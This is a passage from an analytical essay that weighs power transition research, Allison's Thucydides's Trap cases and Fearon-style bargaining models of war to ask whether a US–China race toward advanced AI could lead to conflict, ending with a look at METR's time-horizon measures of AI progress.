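| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Half of the overtakings came with a major war, and none of the other ten observations did. If the observations were independent, the probability of all five wars falling among the overtakings by luck would be under 2%. But the five entries come from at most four wars, so at least one war is counted twice, and the table contains less evidence than it appears to.

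In these data, pairs of countries that stayed equal in power were as peaceful as unequal pairs. Equality was dangerous only when one country was overtaking the other. This fits poorly with balance-of-power theory, which expects trouble from unequal pairs, and with the view that only a clear leader can keep the peace.

### Later tests

Organski and Kugler found the link between overtaking and war only among contenders for the top position. Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, seriously objected to that study's procedure and repeated the test with a different data set and a method they thought more suitable. They found the link again, significant at the 5% level, among all the major powers as well as among the three or four strongest. This makes the result look less like an accident of one data set. It also weakens the idea that these wars are about who runs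 the world, since lesser powers that overtook each other were not competing for the top position.

In Organski's theory, a challenger must be dissatisfied as well as strong, but *The War Ledger* did not measure dissatisfaction in this test. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tried to measure it in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996). They treated an unusually fast military build-up as the sign that a state wanted to change the existing order, and looked at South American rivalries as well as those between the great powers. War was most likely when the two sides were about equal and the challenger was arming quickly. But states also arm because they are afraid or already expect a war, so a build-up may predict war even if dissatisfaction is not the cause.

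In 1997, Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park repeated Organski and Kugler's test with newer estimates of economic output, and again with a composite index used by many scholars of war. They found that the strength of the support for the theory depended on the measure of power. The index combines population, city population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and numbers of soldiers, so it favours large countries with heavy industry. The Soviet Union passed the United States on this index in the early 1970s, but its economic output never reached half the American level. A researcher could therefore count the late Cold War as a peaceful overtaking or as no overtaking at all, depending on the measure.

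DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged the power transition research programme by a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He thought a healthy programme changes in ways that lead to new predictions, while a failing one changes mainly to explain away its mistakes. They found the programme generally healthy. Lemke's extension of it to regional hierarchies, for example, produced new cases to test. But they saw signs of decay in its treatment of when wars begin, who starts them and why. Organski first expected challengers to attack before they caught up, but he and Kugler later found that war came after challengers had overtaken the leading state. For AI, this leaves open whether the United States should worry most while China is catching up or after it has caught up.

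Lebow and Valentino (2009) reached a much harsher verdict in *Lost in transition*. They concluded that power transitions are remarkably rare, usually happen peacefully, and more often result from wars than cause them. The Second World War, for instance, exhausted Britain, ruined Germany and Japan, and left the United States and the Soviet Union far ahead of everyone else. Lebow and Valentino also found that wars between rising and dominant states were infrequent, and that neither side fought mainly to defend or revise the international order.

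Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions. A researcher who compares every pair of major powers will find many more transitions than one who counts only changes in which state is the most powerful. Still, if war often causes transitions, finding both in the same 20-year period is weak evidence that transitions lead to war.

### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularised the phrase "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The best-known count of such cases is the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017). It lists 16 rivalries since the late fifteenth century, 12 of them as ending in war. Xi Jinping raised the trap with Trump at their meetings in May and September 2026.

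The four peaceful cases are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, America's rise past Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says the researchers tried to include every case since 1500 in which a rising power challenged a major ruling one. It says the usual worries about selection bias don't apply, since the study used the whole population of cases rather than a sample.

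Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that selection bias remains a problem, as do unclear definitions and the omission of other causes of war. A complete list of cases requires a clear test for inclusion, and "threatened to displace" leaves plenty of room for judgement. Historians may also recognise a great rivalry more easily if it ended in a major war. The Belfer Center invites readers to propose further cases, which suggests that the list was incomplete.

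Several of the codings are open to dispute:

- In the Dutch–English wars of 1652–74, the Belfer Center's own summary says that Dutch dominance held. England was a serious challenger, but these wars did not accompany a transfer of power.
- The historian Arthur Waldron objects to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 because Japan, the rising state, attacked an established power that had not tried to stop it. This is a problem if the trap means that a frightened ruling power strikes first, but Allison's definition covers attacks by either side.
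- The Cold War counts as peaceful because the United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other, although Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea.
- Germany, Britain and France have been allies throughout the most recent case. It is odd to put them beside pairs of states that were preparing to fight each other.

Grouping these cases together as wars also hides that they began in different ways. In the 1520s, France was the established power, and Francis I urged his allies to invade Habsburg lands because he feared encirclement. In 1630, Sweden was the rising power, and Gustavus Adolphus invaded Germany, partly because he feared that the Habsburgs would reach him next. Copeland's theory of decline fits the French case better than the Swedish one, and neither case clearly supports Organski's picture of a challenger that wants to rewrite the rules.

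Leaving out a few cases changes the 75% rate of war only slightly. Without the modern German case, 12 of 15 rivalries ended in war, or 80%. Leaving out the Dutch and Russo-Japanese cases instead gives ten of 14, or 71%. The lack of a comparison group is a much bigger problem, because nobody can tell whether 75% is high without knowing how often great powers fought when neither was rising quickly.

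If any two rival great powers had a 2% chance of going to war each year, whether or not one was rising, the chance that they would fight at least once in 60 years would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Allison's 12 wars in 16 cases could therefore have occurred even if power transitions had no effect on the risk of war. A fair test would compare pairs of similarly strong states over equal lengths of time, some with a rapid shift in power and some without, and account for other causes of war, such as a shared border. Houweling and Siccama's study is closer to this test than Allison's list is, because it includes pairs in which neither state overtook the other.

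Six of the seven rivalries on Allison's list from before 1815 ended in war, as did six of the seven between 1815 and 1945. Neither of the two since 1945 did. Anyone applying the list to the United States and China must decide whether the older cases still count. In *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, Chan accuses Allison of a "presentist fallacy", meaning he reads the past through present-day concerns. For example, Francis I and Charles V fought partly over inherited claims to Burgundy and Milan, and no dispute between the United States and China is much like that.

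The bias toward Europe goes beyond Allison. In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and David Kang found that scholars in this field drew nearly all their cases from Europe after 1820 and studied the Anglo-German rivalry most. Ma and Kang also examine East Asian history, which Chinese leaders know at least as well as they know Thucydides, and find that internal troubles mattered more to the fall of great states than attacks by rising rivals.

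### How Germany and the United States overtook Britain

Britain faced two rising powers in the late nineteenth century, Germany and the United States, and later went to war only with Germany. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that the German economy was 72% as large as Britain's in 1870 and about 5% larger in 1913. American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. If the size of the shift determined the risk of war, Britain should have feared the United States more than Germany.

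But Germany was much closer, and from 1898 it built a battle fleet in the North Sea that threatened Britain's food imports. Britain built faster, settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, and moved ships back to home waters. In 1912, the British minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin to discuss slowing the naval race. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, but Britain refused because neutrality might have left Germany free to defeat France.

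Britain largely won the naval race. By 1914, it had about three modern battleships for every two German ones, and Germany had gone back to giving its army priority. The crisis that summer began as a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and many of its generals preferred to fight before Russia became stronger. Britain entered the war when Germany invaded Belgium on its way to France.

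The political scientist Joseph Nye uses this sequence to argue that Allison has misread the case. Germany had overtaken Britain economically, but in July 1914 the fear of being overtaken that mattered most was Germany's fear of Russia. Copeland's account explains the German decision better than one based only on Germany's rise and Britain's decline. British fear of Germany still mattered because it helped bring Britain into a war that had begun in eastern Europe.

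The power transition between Britain and the United States also had dangerous moments. In 1895, President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its boundary dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and suggested that the United States might enforce a border drawn by its own commission. Britain agreed to arbitration. In 1901, it let the United States build and control a canal across Central America alone. It accepted an unfavourable Alaskan border in 1903 and then withdrew most of its naval forces from the Americas.

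A rising state may be satisfied as much because bargaining succeeded as because of its character. Organski's theory explains the peace between Britain and the United States by classing the United States as a satisfied power. However, the United States wanted Britain to accept its leadership in the Western Hemisphere, and became easier to satisfy once Britain did. Britain could make these concessions because they did not threaten its survival and because it needed its ships nearer to Germany. It could not have given Germany control of the North Sea on similar terms.

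Shared language, trade and political traditions may also have helped. Two cases that differ in several ways are too few to show which of these mattered most. They do give reason to ask what a rising state wants, and whether the leading state can grant it and remain safe. For the United States and China, export controls on chips are easier to bargain over than the future of Taiwan.

The date when the United States overtook Britain depends on the kind of power being measured. The United States passed Britain in economic output half a century before Britain formally accepted equality in battleships, in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Similarly, a country may lead in AI models years before it leads in wealth or military strength, if it ever does.

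### Did leading states keep order?

Hegemonic stability theory is broader than power transition theory because it also covers trade and money. Lebow and Valentino reject the premise of a dominant state. They argue that Europe and the wider world have almost never had a hegemon, because no state could arrange the system to suit itself for long at the expense of the other major powers.

Nineteenth-century Britain, the standard example of a hegemon, enforced some rules at sea. Its navy spent decades suppressing the Atlantic slave trade and forced Brazil to act against the trade in 1850. Britain had far less control on land. Between 1854 and 1871, great powers fought the Crimean War, a war over Italian unification, the Austro-Prussian War and the Franco-Prussian War, and Britain took part only in the first. In 1863 its prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark might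 have to fight others as well, yet Britain stayed out when Prussia and Austria invaded the following year. Britain's lead at sea gave it little influence over armies in central Europe. An AI leader might likewise be able to control access to compute but not to settle a war over territory.

Trade policy gives the theory mixed support. Britain opened its market in the 1840s and signed a treaty with France in 1860 that led to many other tariff cuts. But Germany raised its tariffs in 1879, when Britain was still the world's leading trading and naval power, and the United States kept high tariffs throughout. The political scientist Timothy McKeown suggested that trade opens when most countries are prosperous and closes when they are in depression. That explains the tariff cuts during the boom of the 1850s and 1860s, and the increases during the downturn after 1873, at least as well as British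 power does.

Kindleberger's main case is the 1930s, when countries failed to supply something they all needed. The United States raised tariffs in 1930, and in 1933 Roosevelt refused to join a plan to stabilise currencies. The American economy was already by far the largest in the world, so size alone did not make the United States lead. Anyone who argues for an AI leader therefore has to show that the leader would be both able and willing to supply safety and access to compute.

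Another explanation economists give for the depth of the Depression is the gold standard. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs showed that countries that left it earlier tended to recover sooner, because they could let their currencies fall and expand their money supply. They could do this without a hegemon. Kindleberger may still be right that a lender of last resort would have stopped the banking panics of 1931 from spreading, but one episode is not enough evidence to settle the question.

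After 1945, the United States helped to rebuild western Europe and Japan, and its major allies have not fought one another since. This is the best evidence that hegemony can be peaceful. But those allies were also mostly democracies that traded heavily and feared the Soviet Union, so American leadership was only one of several possible reasons for the peace. Webb and Krasner found that the allies' trade kept growing after the American lead had shrunk.

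American superiority was less reassuring to states outside the American alliance. In late 1950, China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers against American forces in Korea because Mao feared American troops on his border. China's economy was perhaps a sixth the size of America's, and it had no nuclear weapons. Its alliance with the Soviet Union gave it some protection, but not enough to make the war safe. Korea is a serious problem for the claim that weaker states don't fight a much stronger one, because the same two countries now lead in AI.

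### Why the record is hard to apply to AI

Very large wars are too rare for statistics to give precise answers. *War and Peace* (Levy, 2017) reports that general or "hegemonic" wars have occurred at least once or twice a century since 1500, which gives perhaps ten cases. Great powers now fight each other less often, but their wars have become more severe. There can therefore be too few cases to prove a theory even if the danger it describes is real.

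Researchers can also adjust their measures after they know when the wars happened. Charles Doran argued that war becomes more likely at "critical points", when the trend in a state's relative power changes direction or speed. In *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War*, Houweling and Siccama (1991) found that Doran had later changed some of his dates, and that the changes strengthened the link between critical points and war. They favoured a rival explanation, so they had an interest in finding this. Anyone who dates a turning point in AI will probably face the same temptation to adjust, because the choice of benchmark can change which state or company appears to lead.

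He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding change in times of crises* that the Soviet Union collapsed without a great-power war, leaving the United States as the only superpower. They think nuclear deterrence and weapons that favour defenders make a peaceful transition more likely now than in the past. In their view, the United States and China might fight a limited war, possibly over Taiwan, but a major war between them is unlikely.

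Organski and Kugler thought that nuclear weapons made much less difference than most people assumed. The peace since 1945 does not settle whether they were right, because nuclear deterrence and American superiority would both predict peace for most of that period. Lemke noted in *The Continuation of History* that power transition theory fits the long peace and the quiet end of the Cold War, because the Soviet Union never caught up with the United States economically.

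China's rise is a more recent test of the theory. Adjusted for price differences, its economy overtook that of the United States in the 2010s, and the two countries have not gone to war. But China's economy is still much smaller at market exchange rates, so supporters of the theory can reasonably answer that the transition is not finished. This makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

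A shift in power driven by AI may differ from past ones most in its speed. From 1870 to 1913, Germany's economy grew less than one percentage point a year faster than Britain's, and governments had decades to notice the change, build ships and find allies. None of the cases in these studies resembles Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a lead of a year or two becomes overwhelming. The hopeful forecast by He and colleagues could fail if one power had a foolproof offensive weapon. They accept this but think it unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly.

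### What the findings mean for the four views

The absence of major wars between unequal contenders gives some support to the case for a clear leader, as does Houweling and Siccama's repeat of the test. But *The War Ledger* gives no reason to prefer a clear lead to lasting equality, and the Korean War shows that a weaker state may fight when it thinks its security is at stake. The British and interwar records also suggest that a leader may be unable or unwilling to provide order. These studies measured whole economies, so a lead of a few months in AI models would not count as superiority in any of them.

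Germany's fear of decline in 1914 supports the argument that a bid for dominance could provoke war, but Britain's response to the rise of the United States is evidence that such a war is not automatic. Organski and Kugler found that countries defeated in major wars recovered within two decades and ended up about where they would have been without the war. This is a reason for restraint, because it suggests that a preventive war would only delay a rival. However, a government that expected superintelligence within five years might think that delay was long enough.

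That recovery also fits the view that AI will change the balance of power less than expected. If population and productivity restored Germany and Japan after such destruction, they may matter more than a brief technological lead. The slow rise of Germany and the United States also supports this view, though AI could break the pattern. The nuclear part of the argument has less historical support than the economic part, because nobody can separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the other reasons for peace after 1945.

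Supporters of joint rules can point to the pairs that stayed equal without fighting, the Venezuelan arbitration, and the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the lands they were exploring. The Belfer Center attributes the peace between Spain and Portugal partly to exhaustion after earlier wars, but more to the pope, who could threaten both kings with excommunication. Washington and Beijing recognise no such authority, so the naval limits of 1922, which rival powers agreed to without one, are a closer precedent. Those limits lasted until Japan, which wanted equality with Britain and the United States, withdrew in the 1930s.

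## How a fast or uncertain shift in power can lead to war

Most past power transitions took decades, so they are a poor guide to what governments would do if AI changed the balance of power within a year or two. Political scientists also study war with simple models of bargaining, in which power can shift at any speed. These models help explain why two governments might fight when both would do better by making a deal, but they can't predict how likely a war is.

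### Why a deal should be possible

War is expensive for the winner as well as the loser. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two governments don't avoid this expense by agreeing beforehand to roughly the result they expect from a war. He imagines two players dividing $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole amount, with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each player, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

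There is also a deal that both sides prefer to fighting when one is much stronger. If one player had a 90% chance of winning, fighting would earn that player $70 on average and lose the other $10, so both would prefer to split the money $85 to $15.

Fearon concludes that several common explanations of war are incomplete. A state may consider fighting because no world government can prevent it, because it expects to gain more than it loses, or because its power is declining, but these reasons don't explain why the two sides failed to find a deal that both preferred to war. He thinks rational governments can fail to do so for two main reasons. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't and have reasons to mislead the other, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

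Fearon also considered whether states go to war over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even these disputes leave room for a deal. Two equally strong states could toss a coin for the throne and avoid the destruction of a war, but the loser might ignore the result and fight anyway. Washington and Beijing could in theory draw lots to decide who builds superintelligence first, but neither could count on the other to accept losing.

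### A bargain over ten rounds

An example, with numbers that are not Fearon's or Powell's, shows how a deal can fail when power is shifting. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten rounds. The prize might be trade, territory or influence over other countries. One state has a 50% chance of winning a war in the first round but expects to be weaker from the second round onward. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining prizes, and the declining state loses 1 from the war whether or not it wins.

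The rising state wants to avoid a war while its rival is still strong, so it is willing to hand over all of today's prize. But it cannot commit to handing over later ones. Once it is stronger, it will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting.

War now is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. If its chance of winning falls to 45% and stays there, peace is worth 1 + 9 × 0.45 − 1 = 4.05, slightly more than war, so peace holds. If its chance falls to 30%, peace is worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.7, so the state attacks.

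The war leaves both sides worse off than an even split of the ten prizes would have. If the rising state also loses 1 by fighting, each side can expect 4 from war, compared with 5 from the split. The rising state would happily promise that split today. In the second round, however, the declining state could get only 1.7 by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to give it more, and the declining state can work this out in advance.

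The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance still falls from 50% to 30%, but by only five points a round. Peace then holds throughout, because the rising state can make up for what its rival loses by waiting another round. To do so, it has to hand over 0.95 of the prize in the first round, 0.85 in the second, 0.75 in the third and 0.65 in the fourth. When the whole fall comes at once, even all of one round's prize is too small to make up for the loss. Powell finds the same pattern in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states: fighting breaks out when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

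Even an uncertain decline can cause a war. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance will fall to 30% with probability *q* and will otherwise stay at 50%. Peace is worth 2.7 if the fall happens and 1 + 9 × 0.5 − 1 = 4.5 if it does not, so on average it is worth 4.5 − 1.8*q*. War is worth 4, so the state fights if it thinks the fall is more than about 28% likely, which means it may fight over a decline that probably would not have happened.

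In Fearon's account, a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. Fearon thinks the United States went to war over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to drive a hard bargain with oil importers. The United States did not fear that Iraq would invade it. China might similarly fear an American lead in AI even if it were sure the United States would never invade.

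### What each assumption does

The commitment problem arises from the assumption that the rising state cannot make a binding promise about later prizes. If a court could enforce the promise, the two states could agree on an even split and avoid war. Fearon points out that a rising state can also avoid war by limiting its new strength or giving some away. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. In the example, the rising state would keep the peace if it gave up enough strength to leave its rival with a 45% chance of winning.

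The risk of war also depends on who benefits in later rounds from avoiding it. The example assumes, as Fearon does, that the rising state makes the demands and keeps all of what is saved by not fighting. If the declining state could claim this instead, and each side would lose 1 by fighting, the declining state would get 3.7 in the later rounds. Peace would then be worth 4.7 to it, and it would not attack even if its chance of winning fell to 30%. In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers. If both states are very patient, a 20-point fall in its chance of winning then leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than about a sixth of the value at stake.

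Raising the cost of war prevents it only if the cost exceeds 4. If the cost doubles to 2, war now is worth 3 to the declining state and peace is worth only 1.7, because its threat to fight later has also become weaker. At 4.5, war now is worth 0.5, less than today's prize alone, which is worth 1. The declining state accepts the prize and gets nothing afterward, because it would lose more by fighting later than it could expect to win. Nuclear weapons could keep the peace in this way as long as both sides' weapons could survive an attack.

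Another assumption is that the winner of a war takes all the remaining prizes. An attack that only delayed the rival would be worth much less. Each round of delay would save the declining state roughly 0.2, the difference between a 50% and a 30% share of one prize, so the delay would have to last more than five rounds to make up for the loss of 1 from fighting.

The number of rounds determines how much of the future is at stake. If only three rounds remained, war would be worth 0.5 and today's prize would be enough to prevent it. In the example, a prize in round ten also counts as much as one today, although governments often care less about the distant future.

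Fearon's own model has no final round and gives each future round a lower weight than the one before. The declining state attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the cost of war to the declining state, and δ is how much the declining state values next round's prize as a fraction of this round's. If δ is 0.9, *c* is 1 and *p*₁ is 50%, the right-hand side is 0.01. If the shift raises the rising state's chance to 55%, the left-hand side is −0.005 and peace holds. If the shift raises it to 70%, the left-hand side is 0.13 and the declining state attacks. Both results match the ten-round example.

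### Surprise attacks and dangerous concessions

Powell shows that the same problem can cause both preventive and pre-emptive attacks. If striking first is a large advantage, the decision to negotiate itself shifts power, because it gives the rival the chance to strike first. Suppose each side has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if its rival does. A state that keeps talking risks losing 20 percentage points from its chance of winning, as the declining state did in the example.

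Fearon doubts that a belief in the advantage of attacking first has often caused a war on its own. European leaders held this belief strongly in 1914, but their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such beliefs more likely reduce the number of deals that both sides could accept, which makes any other disagreement more dangerous.

Some concessions also make the other side stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded. In a later model that Powell describes, Fearon found that a state can keep making small concessions without war as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, suddenly shifts the balance by a large amount.

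Selling chips is more like making the small concessions, because a government can limit the number it sells and stop if the buyer becomes threatening. Handing over a copy of a frontier model is closer to giving up the mountain pass, because the government could never be sure of getting it back.

A state may also fight because peace has become too expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best moment, though he never started one. Suppose two equal states share the ten prizes evenly, but one must spend 0.2 a round on defence, or 2 in total, to stop the other from attacking. Peace is then worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the state that pays for defence, and war is worth 4. A country that had to match a rival's enormous spending on data centres year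 after year might face a similar choice.

### When each side knows something the other does not

Disagreement about who would win can also prevent a deal. If both players in Fearon's $100 example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. States may be unable to correct such a mistake by comparing what they know. A weak state has a reason to claim that it is strong, so a strong state that tells the truth may not be believed.

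Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered more in the negotiations. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it told them, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have helped them prepare.

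A state with a powerful AI cyberweapon would have the same difficulty. To prove that the weapon works, the state could show its rival which security flaws the weapon exploits, but the rival would then repair them.

Governments can make their warnings more believable by doing something that a bluffing state would avoid. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because they expected some bluster from Russia whatever it intended. Mobilising an army is more convincing than a warning, but it makes war more likely.

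Better information does not always make war less likely. Powell points out that British leaders were unsure about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made one concession after another in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more about his aims, they became more willing to fight, because they saw that he wanted more than they would give him. A government that learned exactly how far ahead its rival's AI was might also become more inclined to attack.

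Erik Gartzke goes further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, because states with the same incentives and the same uncertainty sometimes fight and sometimes settle. Explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is then like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, researchers can use these models to help identify dangerous conditions, but not to forecast a war over AI.

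### Shifts in power that a rival cannot see

In the ten-round example, the decline happens without anyone choosing it, as it might if one economy grew faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If its rivals can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack may deter it.

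In the example, if the potential riser builds nothing, its rival gets 4, the amount it could expect from fighting, and the riser keeps the other 6. If the riser openly starts a project that will cut its rival's chance of winning a war from 50% to 30%, the rival attacks and each side can expect only 4. Because the riser prefers 6 to 4, it builds nothing and there is no war.

But if it can finish the project before its rival notices, it gives up 0.5 today, as it would have anyway, and only 1.7 in the later rounds. That leaves it with 7.8, less the cost of the project. Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to stop. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without firm evidence that a project exists.

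Suppose the rival thinks that a secret project is 40% likely. Even if it receives the whole of today's prize, peace is worth only 4.5 − 1.8 × 0.4 = 3.78 to it, so it attacks. There is a 60% chance that both sides then suffer the losses of a war over a project that does not exist. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but they found no stockpiles.

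An innocent government cannot clear itself by denying the project, because a guilty one would deny it too. Even imperfect inspections can help. If inspectors would find a real project 80% of the time and they find nothing, the rival should lower its estimate of the chance that the project exists from 40% to about 12%, which is low enough for peace. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 32%, and the rival still attacks.

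AI does not fit this theory neatly. Private companies build data centres to make money, so the growth in data centres is partly military investment and partly ordinary economic growth. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals might have to hold back one of its most valuable industries. Openness also deters a project only if the rival's threat to attack is believable. If war costs 4.5, the rival would not attack even after discovering the project, so the rising state could build it openly.

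### A leader, a challenger and near-equals

In these models, a stable balance of power is peaceful whoever is ahead. Near-equals divide what they are competing for about evenly, a clear leader takes most of it, and in either case neither side gains by fighting. This fits Organski and Kugler's finding that pairs of states that stayed equal were as peaceful as unequal pairs. The danger comes from rapid change, but how much change a state will tolerate depends on its initial strength.

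The following table uses the ten-round example, with a war cost of 1. The declining state's chance of winning falls once, after the first round.

| Declining state | Chance of winning | Value of war now | Value of peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 80%, falling to 75% | 7.0 | 6.75 | War |
| Near-equal | 50%, falling to 45% | 4.0 | 4.05 | Peace |
| Near-equal | 50%, falling to 30% | 4.0 | 2.7 | War |
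| Weaker challenger | 35%, falling to 15% | 2.5 | 1.35 | War |
| Much weaker challenger | 15%, falling to 5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace |

A leader that is losing its lead is the hardest state to satisfy. It already expects about 0.8 of each prize, so it gains only 0.2 even if its rival gives up the whole of today's prize. It will fight if its chance of winning drops by much more than two percentage points in a round, while a state nearly equal to its rival will accept a drop of more than five. This supports Copeland's view that a strong state in decline is dangerous, even if it has no quarrel with the existing rules. For AI, this suggests that a sudden Chinese breakthrough could alarm the United States more than an equally large American one would alarm China.

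The table also partly supports the view that a dominant leader would keep the peace. In this example, a challenger with less than a 20% chance of winning never fights, because today's prize is always worth more to it than war. But a near-equal challenger has to decline a long way before its chance is that low. It can do so without a war if its chance falls by five percentage points a round and the leader compensates it each time, but it will fight if the same decline comes in one or two large steps.

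### Delaney's application to AI

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies both of Fearon's main explanations to superintelligence in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025). Delaney notes that outsiders can measure a rival's data centres more easily than its AI, especially if companies keep their best models to themselves. Spies inside the leading project could reduce the uncertainty.

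He thinks the commitment problem is more serious because, as Patell and Guest also argue, a dominant state would have little to fear from the penalties for breaking a promise. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a better than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so other countries might go to war to stop it. He calls this a pre-emptive war, but it would be a preventive one. Hendrycks and colleagues make essentially the same argument.

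One reader replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10%, because even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces. In the ten-round example, if a decisive advantage would reduce the threatened state's chance of winning to zero, peace would be worth only today's prize of 1, compared with 4.5 if the balance stayed the same. The threatened state would fight once it thought such an advantage was more than about 14% likely, so it would attack if it shared Delaney's estimate and wait if it shared the reader's.

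But Delaney's estimate applies only after a country has reached superintelligence alone, so its rivals would have to consider how likely that was. They would also be more patient if war had a higher cost. At a cost of 3, they would fight only if they thought a decisive advantage was more than one-third likely, and at 4 or more they would not fight at all.

Delaney suggests that better lie detection might let governments confirm that foreign leaders mean to keep their treaties. This would help with hidden intentions, but Fearon's commitment problem can cause a war even if each side knows what the other wants. Delaney also proposes an AI system that refuses to help its own country disempower others, which resembles Patell and Guest's proposal. This comes closer to solving the commitment problem because it would also limit what a future government could do.

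In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put rough numbers on how a confrontation might go, with the United States in the lead:

- He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
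- If it did so, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

Together, the three figures imply about a 25% chance that Chinese action would slow American AI and the United States would accept it, and a 17% chance that China would act and the United States would not back down. The actions he has in mind start with cyberattacks, so the 17% is not an estimate of the chance of war. All three figures are one researcher's judgement, and he treats them as largely independent.

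Delaney also describes reasons why China might hold back. China would not expect a lasting decline if it expected to copy American models, a possibility Mueller also raises. Even a dominant United States might leave China alone if forcing it to submit would be expensive, so the later peace might be less bad than Chinese leaders feared. The United States could also add compute so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. In the ten-round example, however, small steps prevent war only because the rising state hands over most of the prize in each of the early rounds. If it took the same small steps and offered nothing, its rival would attack in the first round.

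## How fast and how visibly AI capability is shifting

In the bargaining models, war can come when power shifts too fast to compensate for, or when a rival cannot see the shift clearly. AI progress in 2026 is fast by most measures, but it is hard to follow from outside, and even researchers inside the leading companies are unsure how fast it is.

### How researchers measure the pace

The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the tasks take people, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours can do about half of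 the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

METR first found that the time horizon doubled every seven months. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, gives a similar figure of tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies are already using much of their compute for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

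METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Outsiders lack the data to check whether it did.

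However, equal multiples of task length can represent different gains in AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

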